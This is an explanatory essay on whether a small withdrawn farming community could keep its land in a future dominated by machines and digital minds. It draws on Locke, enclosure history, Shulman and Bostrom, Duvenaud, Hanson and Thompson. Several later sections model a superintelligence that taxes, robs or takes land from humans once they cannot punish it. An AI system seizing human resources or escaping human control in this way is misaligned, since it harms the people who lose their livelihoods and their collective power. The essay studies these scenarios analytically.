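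The Niger Delta is closer to what a withdrawn community might face. Its oil pays for much of Nigeria's government, but producing it requires little work from local people. In 2011, United Nations investigators found families in one community drinking well water with over 900 times the recommended limit of benzene, which causes cancer. Norway is also rich in oil and has strict environmental laws, but its citizens can vote out a government that fails to protect them. People in a machine-dominated economy may have lost much of that influence.

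American clean air laws also protect people who do no paid work. Many of the deaths these laws prevent are among pensioners, who still vote. This suggests that political influence matters more than economic usefulness, at least while people can have one without the other. A small community that had withdrawn from public life would have little of either, and would benefit mainly from rules that larger groups had won for themselves.

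Even the calculations behind these rules depend partly on wages. Qiang and colleagues value each premature death at about $11 million, and American regulators generally derive such figures from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If wages collapsed and the figure fell by 40%, catalytic reduction on a new turbine would no longer be worth its cost, even over 30 years. A government could keep the old value by law, and machines might make the equipment much cheaper. But a regulator who updated the figure could weaken the protection without anyone deciding that people mattered less.

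Compensation has a similar weakness. If a data centre's pumping ruined 100 acres of corn a year, each lost harvest would be worth about $72,000 before costs, which a large operator could easily pay. The community would have the money but still no water for its next crop. A court order to stop the pumping would help more, as would land at the head of a valley, where no one upstream could take the water first, although neither would protect the community from a warmer planet.

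## The charge that the community wastes resources

In Duvenaud's scenario, outsiders regard the commune as "criminally decadent" because its acre could support other beings. A community can lose its land to a tax, a power line or a polluted river even if no one objects to how its members live, but a government that shared the outsiders' view would find it easier to raise the tax, approve the power line or take the farm.

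Landowners can waste land by leaving it idle, by using it less productively than someone else would, or by using it for beings who matter less, or benefit less, than others who could have it. A farming community doesn't leave its land idle, but it almost certainly gets less from it than machines could, because an acre of solar panels already brings in about 25 times as much money as an acre of corn. Whether the community keeps land from beings with a stronger claim to it depends on several disputed premises about digital minds.

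### Locke's rules for owning land

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke asked how anyone could come to own part of an Earth that God had given to everyone in common. He answered that people own their bodies and their work, so a person who picks an acorn or ploughs a field mixes labour with it and makes it their own. Land that nobody improves is "waste", he argued, and anyone may start farming it.

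Locke thought this benefited everyone, because farmed land yields so much more than wild land. He cautiously put the difference at ten to one, but thought it was closer to a hundred to one. Someone who lives from ten farmed acres instead of 100 wild ones, he reasoned, gives 90 acres back to mankind. He also compared an English acre that produced £5 worth of wheat a year with an equally good acre in America, and valued what a Native American got from the American acre at less than a thousandth as much.

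Locke also set two limits on what people may take. They must leave "enough, and as good" for others, as someone who drinks from a river does, and they may take only what they can use before it spoils. If the grass in a field rots or the fruit falls unpicked, somebody else may take the land, even if it is fenced.

A community that eats what it grows easily meets Locke's rule against spoilage. A company with a million acres of solar panels would also meet it, as long as it sold the power. Locke accepted that money lets people hold far more land than they could use themselves, because gold doesn't spoil.

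The requirement to leave enough for others is harder to meet on a crowded planet. Locke applied it to people taking unowned land, but the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a similar limit binds later owners, which would include a modern community that had bought its land. In his example, if every other water hole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person. A vegetarian community with electric machines uses 0.16 hectares per person, much less than an equal share today. If a trillion digital minds also counted, an equal share would be about 48 square metres.

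Locke measured land's productivity by the food, clothing and comfort it provided for people, not by the money it earned. He also assumed that people who needed less land would leave the rest to others. His arithmetic might seem to imply that a company earning as much from four acres of solar panels as farmers earned from 100 acres of corn would give 96 acres back to mankind, but machines that kept multiplying would use those acres too.

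### From idle land to less productive land

In *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758), the Swiss legal philosopher Emmerich de Vattel applied similar reasoning to whole nations. He claimed that if every nation had lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild fruit, the Earth could not have supported a tenth of its population, and he concluded that every nation has a duty to farm. He thought that peoples who live by hunting or herding occupy more land than they would need as farmers, and so had "no reason to complain" if more crowded nations took part of it.

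Vattel also held that settlers could claim only land they actually occupied and used. He called the Spanish conquest of Peru and Mexico a "notorious usurpation", and he praised the Puritans of New England and William Penn's Quakers for buying their land from Native Americans.

Vattel was much less restrained about land inside a country. He wrote that a ruler should suppress or limit any common rights that stop owners from enclosing their land and farming it as profitably as possible. He believed the nation was entitled to the greatest revenue its soil could produce. A family that cultivates every corner of its farm still falls short of that standard if a neighbour would earn more from the same land. Vattel had farming in mind, but a government could apply the same rule to a vegetable farm on a good site for a data centre.

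Colonists had used the argument about idle land before either man wrote. In 1629 John Winthrop, soon to be governor of Massachusetts, argued that the local people enclosed no land and had no settled homes, so the English could take whatever land those people did not need. Many founders of the United States later read Vattel. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), lawyers disputing a title bought from Native Americans cited Locke's chapter to argue that hunters could not own the vast areas they roamed. The US Supreme Court declined to decide whether farmers may expel hunters, but it ruled against the buyers on the basis of European discovery and conquest.

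The colonists' description was often false. Many peoples of eastern North America grew maize, beans and squash. The Cherokee had farms and a written constitution when the US Army drove them from their land in 1838, and Native Americans later lost most of their remaining land under the Dawes Act. Accusing people of wasting land could make seizing it look respectable, but farming it well did not protect them if their neighbours wanted it.

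Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant to justify colonisation. He had been secretary to the owners of the Carolina colony and to the Council for Trade, as the University of Maryland's *A Political Treatise for the Ages* notes. James Tully and Barbara Arneil have argued that he wrote the chapter partly to defend English claims in America. David Armitage strengthened their case by showing that Locke was revising Carolina's constitution in 1682, around the time he probably wrote the chapter.

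Other readers see Locke's chapter mainly as a reply to Robert Filmer, who traced the power of kings to God's gift of the world to Adam, and Locke returns to Adam several times. Elsewhere in the book he denies that even a just conqueror gains the land of the people he defeats, and Carolina's first constitution said that the native people's religion gave settlers no right to expel them. But the passage on conquest makes an exception for unused land, and Locke counted hunting grounds as largely unused. Whatever he intended, that narrow idea of use was the justification colonists needed. A withdrawn community could face the same difficulty if outsiders decided that growing vegetables left most of its sunlight unused.

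### What English enclosure did

The enclosure of English villages is a better test of whether ending "waste" makes land more productive, because detailed records survive. According to the Hoover Institution, more than a third of English parishes in 1750 still had shared commons and open fields, in which each farmer owned scattered strips. Villagers could graze animals on the fields after harvest, cut turf and bracken for fuel, and dig clay and stone for building. People called some of this common land "waste" even though villagers used it constantly.

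Locke wrote that nobody could enclose an English common without the agreement of all the other commoners, but Parliament later let the owners of about three-quarters of a parish's land by value overrule the rest (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, 2024). Commissioners then divided the parish into compact private farms. Villagers had to come forward and prove their rights, many of which were informal.

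Enclosure was also expensive. It cost at least £12 an acre on average, so the owner of 20 acres could owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Some small owners probably had to sell their land. In Barton-upon-Humber, three families owned 63% of the parish after enclosure.

Villages that had already enclosed much of their land had less to gain from an Act of Parliament, so a simple comparison of enclosed parishes with the others would be misleading. Heldring and colleagues therefore relied on the element of luck in whether a petition for enclosure succeeded. Committees of local members of Parliament checked each petition against a long list of legal requirements, and petitions succeeded more often in some areas than in others. They used the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes to predict whether a parish would be enclosed, then compared farming around 1830.

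They found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. One likely reason is that farmers could plant turnips or rotate their crops without getting the whole village to agree. Roads also improved. But enclosure made landholding much more unequal. The Gini coefficient rose by 0.22 in a sample where it averaged 0.74. The coefficient is 0 when all plots have the same value and close to 1 when a single plot accounts for nearly all the value.

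The 45% figure applies to parishes whose enclosure depended on how easily a petition could pass. For the average parish, the estimated effect is 75–78% smaller, or about 10%. Judging by land rents, productivity rose by about 7.5%. Earlier historians' estimates of the rise in yields ranged from roughly 2% to 25% or more. None of these wheat figures includes the turf and firewood that villagers lost. Enclosure probably made farming more productive, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

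The people who lost their rights often did not share in the gain. The number of small landowners fell by 21% in enclosed Northamptonshire parishes but did not change in the others, according to the Cato Institute. Karl Marx called enclosure a form of robbery. Most historians now find little corruption in the process, but a lawful process can still be unfair, and fewer than one person in ten could vote for the Parliament that ran it.

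More people left enclosed parishes, and they were more likely to settle in industrial areas but no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing. Their lives were often hard, but they could still find employers, which landless people in a machine-dominated economy might not be able to do.

### The argument from digital minds

Supporters of enclosure claimed that the same land could produce more for people. The outsiders in Duvenaud's scenario make a different claim, that the land should serve other beings altogether. Their argument needs four premises:

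1. Digital minds can have welfare, which means that their lives can go well or badly for them.
2. They get more welfare than people do from the same land and energy.
3. We ought to maximise total welfare.
4. Taking the acre from the commune would increase the total.

If all four are true, the acre should go to the digital minds.

Nozick imagined a similar case in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Suppose a loaf of bread gives an ordinary person one unit of welfare but gives a "utility monster" a hundred. A utilitarian would have to give the monster every loaf, even if everyone else starved. Nozick thought this conclusion was unacceptable and therefore rejected utilitarianism.

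Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that "super-beneficiaries", beings far better than humans at turning resources into welfare, may become possible. They distinguish these from "super-patients", whose interests count for more because they have a higher moral status. Some philosophers deny that anyone could have a higher moral status than a human, so Shulman and Bostrom rely mainly on super-beneficiaries.

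They describe nine ways that digital minds could gain more from resources than people do. The simplest is that a digital mind could need less energy to live. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Copying would let their numbers grow as fast as people could build computers. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, but doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so speed alone doesn't produce more life per acre.

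Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. A few seconds in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our greatest pleasures, but designers could give digital minds a different balance. If welfare means getting what one wants, designers could also create minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind whose only wish is for at least fourteen stars to exist.

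*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom mix two cases, one in which a single digital mind might benefit more than any human could and another in which many ordinary digital minds might together benefit more. Duvenaud's millions of minds mostly fit the second case. The difference matters to people who deny that small benefits to many can add up to justify a great loss to one. They could reject a plan to starve a farmer so that a million minds each had a slightly better day, but they would find it harder to object if each of those minds would otherwise die.

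### Doubts about machine experience

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has experiences. Some researchers think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, in which case the right computer could have it. Others think it depends on having a living body. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitable AI could be conscious, and add that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness. If they are wrong about machine consciousness, the computers on that acre might feel nothing.

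This doubt is a weaker defense of the community than it seems, because enough minds can make up for a small chance that they have experiences. In the table, each mind is assumed to have as much welfare as a person if it has any. The table uses the earlier middle estimate of 350 minds per acre, then Duvenaud's lower figure of a million.

| Community of 100 people | Minds that could replace each person | Chance of experience at which the two sides are equal |
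|---|---|---|
| One acre, 350 minds per acre | 3.5 | 29% |
| 40 acres, 350 minds per acre | 140 | 0.7% |
| 40 acres, one million minds per acre | 400,000 | 0.00025% |

Anyone who compares only expected welfare would have to clear the community off the 40-acre farm for a chance slightly better than one in 400,000 that the machines replacing it felt anything. Most people would think this reckless. Nobody could bring the community back if the machines turned out to feel nothing, whereas waiting for better evidence would only delay the change. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to the extreme conclusion, but they find it more plausible to reserve at least some resources for existing people.

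### Rights and duties to people who already exist

People who believe in property rights can reject the third premise. On many such views, it would be generous of the commune to give away its land but wrong for anyone else to take it. Nozick held a view like this.

But rights to equal treatment could let digital minds claim the land's value or a share of public money. Suppose a government divides $1 trillion a year among 100 million people, giving each $10,000. If 9.9 billion digital minds also qualify, each recipient gets $100. That might be enough to run a digital mind, but a person couldn't live on it. The digital minds would also outnumber people 99 to one, so if they could vote, they could change the property laws. To avoid these outcomes, as Shulman and Bostrom explain, a government would have to favour humans over minds of equal status or limit how fast digital minds could multiply.

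They think some limits on digital minds could be fair. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict how many each person made. If people could copy themselves before an election, governments might make the copies share one vote. A rule that would be acceptable for humans with these abilities may be acceptable for digital minds too.

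Another reply is that we owe more to people who exist than to people who might exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy rather than creating happy people. On this view, nobody wrongs a digital mind by failing to create it, but evicting the commune would wrong its members. Vattel's crowded Europeans already existed and needed food, whereas the minds that might run on the acre need nothing until someone creates them.

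A strict version of this view implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people born in future centuries. Most people would therefore accept only a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight. The reply also fails once the digital minds exist. A company could create a billion of them on rented land and then ask the government to find them somewhere to live.

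Many people also feel entitled to favour their own group, and states spend far more on their poorest citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend racial oppression. They also note that if we owe more to those who share our social life, that group could include AI systems that work as our assistants and administrators. A community that had cut its ties with outsiders would have a weak claim on them under this principle, because they might feel closer to their AI assistants than to a village they never visited.

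The same argument could also apply to the digital minds that got the acre. If the energy efficiency of computers kept improving by 40% a year, new minds could run on less than a hundredth of the energy needed by minds designed 14 years earlier. Anyone who wanted to maximise welfare would then have to replace the older minds too. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to cause frequent replacements, and suggest that minds deleted so young might have an especially strong claim to compensation.

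### A small share for humans

Someone who accepts the first three premises can still doubt that taking this community's land would help much. If the computers would do nearly as well in a desert, moving them onto the farm would add very little welfare, and the members would lose their home.

Shulman and Bostrom extend this point to the future as a whole. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. People on both sides who are unsure which moral view is right, or which side would win a conflict, therefore have reason to support the compromise.

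Whether 0.01% would be enough depends on how much the economy grows and what people receive a share of. After ten doublings of the economy, 0.01% of output would equal about a tenth of today's world output, and after 14 it would exceed all of it. The same share of the Earth's land is about 1.5 million hectares, enough for roughly nine million vegetarians farming with electric machines. The same share of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The compromise could be very generous if it divided the solar system, but if it divided only the Earth, most people would have no farm.

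Shulman and Bostrom think reaching the agreement would be easier than keeping it after digital minds outnumber and outperform humans. They suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it, but ask whether it is permissible to design a being's wishes so that it consents to a smaller share for itself. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect existing rules, but many more would object if parents edited their children's genes to make them obedient.

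### Duvenaud's reply

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud rejects the idea that humans must prove they deserve their place. "In some sense we decide what is morally deserving," he says. He would also be surprised if the best possible world required everyone alive today to die or suffer. People should therefore keep control and decide for themselves, and they could keep the Earth as something like a nature reserve with Amish-style communities.

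Duvenaud is a moral anti-realist, meaning he thinks what is right ultimately depends on minds rather than on independent facts. Wiblin objected that if there are objective moral facts, fixing today's values forever could be as bad as fixing the science of the year 1000. Duvenaud answered that this makes little practical difference, because even if moral facts exist, AI systems shaped by competition would probably care about growth instead. He concluded that people who want the moral truth to prevail should still keep control.

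Wiblin then suggested that humans might mistreat AI systems indefinitely, which could make it better to hand power to the machines. Duvenaud thought this was possible, but that handing over power was unlikely to be the best choice, because a machine civilisation might mistreat its own AI systems.

He also doubts that people are as indifferent to being replaced as they first seem. At first he thought he might not mind if another kind of being ran the Earth in a thousand years. Then he thought of his children's descendants and asked on which day somebody would kill, starve or replace them. He lists the family farm among the things people value but competition would eliminate.

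This is a good reason for humanity as a whole to keep control, but it gives a single commune little protection. A human majority that prefers digital minds to the commune may decide what counts as deserving. If machines decide instead, the commune has no moral fact to appeal to on Duvenaud's view. It could still appeal to a property right that outsiders had already agreed to respect, but whether they honoured it would depend on their own values and interests.

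### When the accusation could influence politics

Duvenaud expects fast-growing companies and governments to come to see people as "meddlesome parasites" who demand a large share of output. Supporters of the machine economy might call policies that protect humans *speciesist*, meaning that they favour one species without a good moral reason, as racists favour one race. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word to criticise how people treat animals. Duvenaud thinks advocating pro-human policies could even become illegal in practice.

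Present opinion is a long way from that. In 2023, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 people who already used AI for their mental health. Of these, 38% favoured limited rights for advanced AI, 34% favoured none, and only 8% thought such systems should eventually have rights like those of humans. The result may not apply to Americans generally.

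Survey answers also depend on the question and on who takes part. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* reviews surveys in which only minorities in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand supported any legal rights for robots. In other surveys it reviews, people showed AI more moral consideration when researchers described it as able to feel. The Sentience Institute compared a nationally representative sample with a paid online panel. The panel members had more experience with AI but showed less moral concern for it, so familiarity may not make people more sympathetic.

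In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% of Americans surveyed at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. A person could agree out of sympathy for machines or fear of them.

Some American states have moved to deny AI legal personhood, the status that would let a system own property or sue in its own name. Idaho banned it in 2022 and Utah in 2024. In September 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Such laws would stop a digital mind from owning the commune's acre, but a company could still own it and run digital minds there, and legislatures can repeal the laws. Meanwhile, in August 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare mattered.

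Concern for AI systems wouldn't automatically lead to demands for land. Most people accept that pigs can suffer, and many countries restrict how farmers treat them, but no government gives pigs farmland of their own. Digital minds could win more than animals have because they could argue for themselves. Wiblin expects some would campaign for legal rights, and he doubts that beings more numerous, productive and persuasive than humans would go without such rights forever.

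The accusation would be most dangerous to the commune if digital minds had public sympathy and political influence by the time land became scarce. While people still held most of the votes, a politician who proposed evicting farmers to make room for digital minds would probably lose. Once people had lost their influence, outsiders could take the land without persuading them.

Digital minds that don't exist yet can't campaign for the acre, so the companies that would host them would probably campaign instead. Those companies would stand to gain, as did the landowners who petitioned for enclosure in England. A company might not need to mention digital minds, since the promise of jobs and tax revenue was enough to justify the taking in *Kelo*.

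## Why a stronger society might leave the community alone

Outsiders could think the community wasteful and still leave it alone. They might have any of five reasons:

- *Cost.* Taking the land would cost more than it yields.
- *Shared rules.* Their own property depends on the same laws as the community's.
- *Affection.* They value the community for its own sake, much as people value a nature reserve.
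- *A promise.* They have agreed to leave it alone, and someone can hold them to the agreement.
- *Indifference.* The community has nothing they want.

Powerful states already leave some small groups alone, usually for several of these reasons at once.

### What the Amish exemptions depend on

The Amish owe much of their freedom to exemptions from laws that bind other Americans. In 1961 tax officials seized three plough horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania. He had refused to pay Social Security tax because he believed the church should look after its own members. The seizure caused a public outcry, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of churches with such beliefs. Exempt members must give up their claim to benefits, so the exemption costs the government little. Their church must also have existed continuously since the end of 1950, which rules out any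 new commune.

The Amish won exemptions from school laws in a similar way. In 1965 Iowa officials tried to put Amish children on a bus to a public school, and a newspaper photographed the children running into a cornfield. Iowa's legislature created an exemption two years later. In Wisconsin, a court fined three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish, $5 each for keeping their 14- and 15-year-olds out of high school. The US Supreme Court sided with the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). It found that the Amish supported themselves, obeyed the law and taught their children useful work, so the state had little to gain from requiring another year or two of school.

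Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that probably few other religious groups could make such a strong case. He added that the Constitution's protection of religion would not cover someone like Henry David Thoreau, the writer who withdrew to a cabin at Walden Pond, because Thoreau's reasons were philosophical and personal. Duvenaud's commune, whose members simply want to live well together, would lack that protection for the same reason.

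*United States v. Lee* (1982) shows how narrow the exemptions are. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed other Amish people but paid no Social Security tax on their wages, and tax officials billed him for about $27,000. The exemption covered only the self-employed, and all nine justices agreed that Lee had to pay. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that people who choose to go into business can't exempt themselves on religious grounds from laws that bind everyone else in business. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers.

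In each of these cases the state gave up very little, and much of the pressure to give it up came from voters who were not Amish. The Amish still pay property tax, and governments can still take their land to build a road. Their history is good evidence that a powerful state will tolerate an unusual group when it gives up little by doing so, but much weaker evidence about what a state would do if the group's land were worth millions of dollars an acre.

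### Isolated peoples

The Sentinelese, who live on an Indian island about the size of Manhattan, have even less to offer outsiders, since they neither trade nor pay taxes. From the 1960s to the late 1990s, Indian officials occasionally visited North Sentinel Island with coconuts and other gifts. The islanders sometimes accepted them but fired arrows at visitors who came too close, according to Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025). India then stopped seeking contact. It watches from a distance and bans outsiders from going within five nautical miles of the island, under a regulation that dates from 1956. The Sentinelese killed two men whose fishing boat drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and India did not prosecute any of the islanders.

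India treats another island in the same archipelago very differently. Great Nicobar lies near one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and the government plans to build a huge port there, whereas it has no use for the island it protects. Survival International warns that the project could wipe out Great Nicobar's Shompen people, most of whom also avoid outsiders.

Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. These people know outsiders exist but avoid lasting contact with them. The organisation estimates that logging, mining and other resource extraction threaten 96% of the groups. Loggers threaten nearly 65%, miners more than 40% and drug traffickers more than 30%. It believes almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years if these activities continue.

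These are a campaigning organisation's own estimates, and the Associated Press attributed them to it in *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025). The researchers listed a group only if they had well-tested direct accounts from at least two sources, or evidence that a government had verified. Their estimates of how soon a group might disappear depend much more on judgement. The total also mixes different units. Brazil counts eight groups of uncontacted Yanomami separately, while the roughly 750 Mashco Piro in Peru count as one people. In 2000 the organisation knew of only about 70 peoples, but the increase since then reflects better evidence rather than a recovery.

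Legal recognition of their land helps these groups but doesn't always keep outsiders out. In Brazil, 88 of them live on land that the state at least partly recognises as Indigenous, and 36 live on land with no such status. Illegal gold miners have invaded even recognised Yanomami land, sometimes with the help of local politicians.

The groups that are still isolated are a poor guide to what happens when outsiders want a community's land, because most of them live where outsiders found the land hard to reach or not worth taking. Even there, many were left alone only until somebody found gold or needed timber. Many peoples on fertile or accessible land lost it long ago. The Juma of Brazil were once numerous, but gunmen sent by local colonists killed at least 60 of them in 1964, and only three sisters from the known families are left.

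Affection offers only limited protection too. A nature reserve usually exists to preserve a species or a landscape, so its managers may cull deer when there are too many. A society that liked having farming villages might likewise be content to keep only a few.

### Whether shared law protects the weak

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that people should worry more about whether they share a law with future robots than about whether they share values with them. He compares the problem to choosing a country for retirement. A sensible retiree would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft rather than study surveys of the locals' beliefs. Hanson thinks that once robots are far more capable than people, people will be like these retirees, with few skills to sell and a need for neighbours who respect their savings. People could prosper if robots kept the peace with them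 under the same law robots used among themselves.

The argument works because breaking a shared law can cost the strong more than they gain. Suppose machines own property worth $1,000 trillion, and a community's 40-acre farm would sell for $240 million at the northern Virginia price. If seizing the farm raised every owner's risk of losing their property by one in a million, the machines' expected loss would be $1 billion, about four times what the farm is worth. But if everybody understood that only humans' property was at risk, machines would lose nothing except the cost of the eviction.

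American history suggests that the strong can protect their own property without protecting a weaker group's, since settlers' titles to their farms stayed secure while Congress broke its promises about Native American land. A shared law protects a weak group best when the group is hard to separate from everyone else. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that people and robots live intermingled and use the same institutions, so that many alliances based on shared interests include both. A community that withdraws makes itself easy to separate. Someone who holds shares in the same companies as machines has allies whenever a government threatens shareholders, whereas a village that lives from its own fields has few.

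Pensioners can keep their property even though they no longer work. Younger people have a selfish reason to respect that property, because they expect to grow old themselves. Machines might have a similar reason to respect human property if each generation of machines expected a newer one to overtake it.

Readers raised two good objections under Hanson's original post. One was that engineers who can build robots to obey the law can presumably give them other values too, so people don't have to choose between the two. The other was that a law protects nobody once one party is strong enough to ignore it. Hanson accepts that newcomers might vote to overturn the law that existing residents rely on.

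### When a superintelligence would trade and when it would steal

Even a machine too strong to punish might stop short of taking everything. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which people own and produce. It gets the zinc in whatever way costs it least. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, starts with a case in which people are fairly strong and then weakens their position step by step:

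- *People can punish theft.* If punishing the machine costs them less than putting up with the theft, their threat is believable, and the machine buys the zinc.
- *People can't punish it but can move to a rival's territory.* The machine takes only part of the zinc, so that they stay.
- *People are trapped with one machine.* It taxes them instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything stop producing.
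- *The machine has only one chance to take anything.* People produce just enough for themselves, and the machine must pay in advance if it wants more.

When people can't punish the machine but it expects to deal with them for years, it holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the machine gets in the year it takes everything, and s is what it can get in each later year. T is what it gets every year if it takes only part. δ measures its patience, as the value it places on a tonne of zinc next year relative to a tonne now. If S is 100 tonnes, s is 10 and T is 40, the machine takes only part as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan.

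When the machine has only one chance, patience matters because it makes a later delivery of zinc more valuable to the machine. The machine pays in advance if that delivery is worth more to it than ignoring people. Otherwise it leaves them at subsistence, because robbing people who have almost nothing would waste its energy and attention. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is impatient.

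Thompson's model seems to predict that a superintelligence would ignore a withdrawn community, which already produces only for itself, but this depends on the machine wanting something that people have to make. The community's main asset is its land, which is there whether or not anyone farms it. Suppose the machine could cover the fields with computers and earn the equivalent of 100 tonnes from them every year. S and s are then both 100, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 60, which is false however patient the machine is. A more patient machine would have even more reason to take the land, because it would place a higher value on the future income.

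Fleeing to a rival would save the members but not their farm. Thompson also considers a machine that has no use for people but harms them by accident, such as through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but a community with no outside income would have little to pay with. He accepts that the taxed population in his argument might in effect be slaves, whom a rational owner would keep healthy and productive.

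Grace (2023) argues that humans would trade with ants if we could talk to them. She is responding to people who expect machines to steal and who often point out that we don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Machines will be able to talk to people, which removes one obstacle to trade. Even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which would be less trouble for the machine than killing them.

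Grace accepts that machines may eventually do everything people can do. People would then be less useful to machines than talking ants would be to us. Her simplest bargain is also a poor fit for a farming community, because its members would be giving up their land to save their lives.

### Whether the two economies could drift apart

Some people argue that superintelligent machines would want resources that humans hardly use and would move to places that suit computers better than the Earth does, such as orbit or the asteroids. Humans would go on growing food, building houses and looking after one another, and their descendants might live as though superintelligence had never happened. Neither side would gain much by disturbing this "separation equilibrium".

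This is more plausible in the distant future than in the decades before it. Machines would have to build their first space industries with metal and energy from the Earth, and they might damage it badly before they left. Even people who expect separation accept that the transition would be extremely dangerous. The machines might also insist that nobody build another superintelligence, which could compete with them. A farming village could easily comply, but it could not make the rest of humanity do so.

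Another reassurance is that losing power would change little for most people, because they have so little already. An ordinary person can't affect the price of bread, almost never decides an election, and has no say in which technologies engineers invent, yet many people are happy. If machines ran the same institutions and people still received an income, most people's daily lives might improve. The heirs of European aristocrats lost their families' political power but live more comfortably than their ancestors did.

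The argument is right about individuals but leaves out their collective power. One vote rarely matters, but a government that let half its citizens go hungry would lose the next election, and that threat also protects people who never vote. The Amish gained their exemptions partly because other Americans could pressure Congress. If people collectively lost that power, each of them would lose a protection they had never noticed.

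Machines might still support people out of sympathy, or to show other machines that they treat weaker partners well. A few sympathetic machines might be enough, because a village would need so little of their resources. But intense competition could end even small acts of charity, and one hostile neighbour could take the land unless somebody stopped it.

### A permanent share of the Earth

An enforced promise would be more dependable than sympathy. Wiblin expects people to secure a permanent share of the Earth. That share could be large, and in the interview with 80,000 Hours he mentions half of the Earth's surface as an example. Half of the world's land would give eight billion people about 0.9 hectares each. That is more than five times what a vegetarian community with electric machines uses per person, though much of it would be desert or ice.

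Duvenaud doubts that anyone could make this promise for everybody. In his example of a monkey living beside a growing city, suppose the monkey has 100 neighbours, each with a 99% chance of leaving the jungle alone for a generation. The chance that all of them do is only 37%. A city government could replace these 100 decisions with one, which is why Duvenaud suspects every stable good outcome involves strong global coordination. He also fears such coordination, because a global authority could make its first mistakes permanent.

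A promise to leave the community alone would have to cover more than its boundary. People would need rights to the rivers that cross it, limits on how much outsiders could warm the planet, and a ban on selling the land to machines. Someone would also have to decide whether the reserve grew with its population, and whether a simulated copy of a person could claim a share. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans a small fraction of all resources, would raise most of the same questions.

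Antarctica is perhaps the closest existing example. Twelve countries agreed in 1959 to use it only for peaceful purposes, and a 1991 agreement banned mining there. Both agreements have largely held, although no police force enforces them. But nobody has yet found a way to mine Antarctica at a profit, so countries have had little reason to break the ban. The countries that signed can also protect their own interests, whereas people on a reserve might depend entirely on the other side's good faith.

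### Three ways to restrain competition

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks what could stop competition from pushing the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He calls such an outcome an "evolutionary future", and his main example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming got more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move, die or take up farming. A farming village beside a machine economy might now lose out in the same way.

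Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. Each restrains competition, but none guarantees that whoever holds power will care about a small community.

| Condition | How it restrains competition | How a community could still lose its land |
|---|---|---|
| World government | It can ban a profitable practice everywhere | The government wants the land itself |
| Strong coordination between states | They agree not to use an advantage | The agreement leaves small communities out |
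| Strong defensive advantage | A territory can ignore its rivals, because attacking it is too hard | The territory's own rulers take the land |

Assadi argues that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one of three conditions will hold: a world government, strong coordination or a defensive advantage. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 30% chance if there is no world government, and a defensive advantage a 20% chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39%. If competition always wins in that case, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 39%. The starting percentages are invented, and Assadi doesn't recommend any particular ones.

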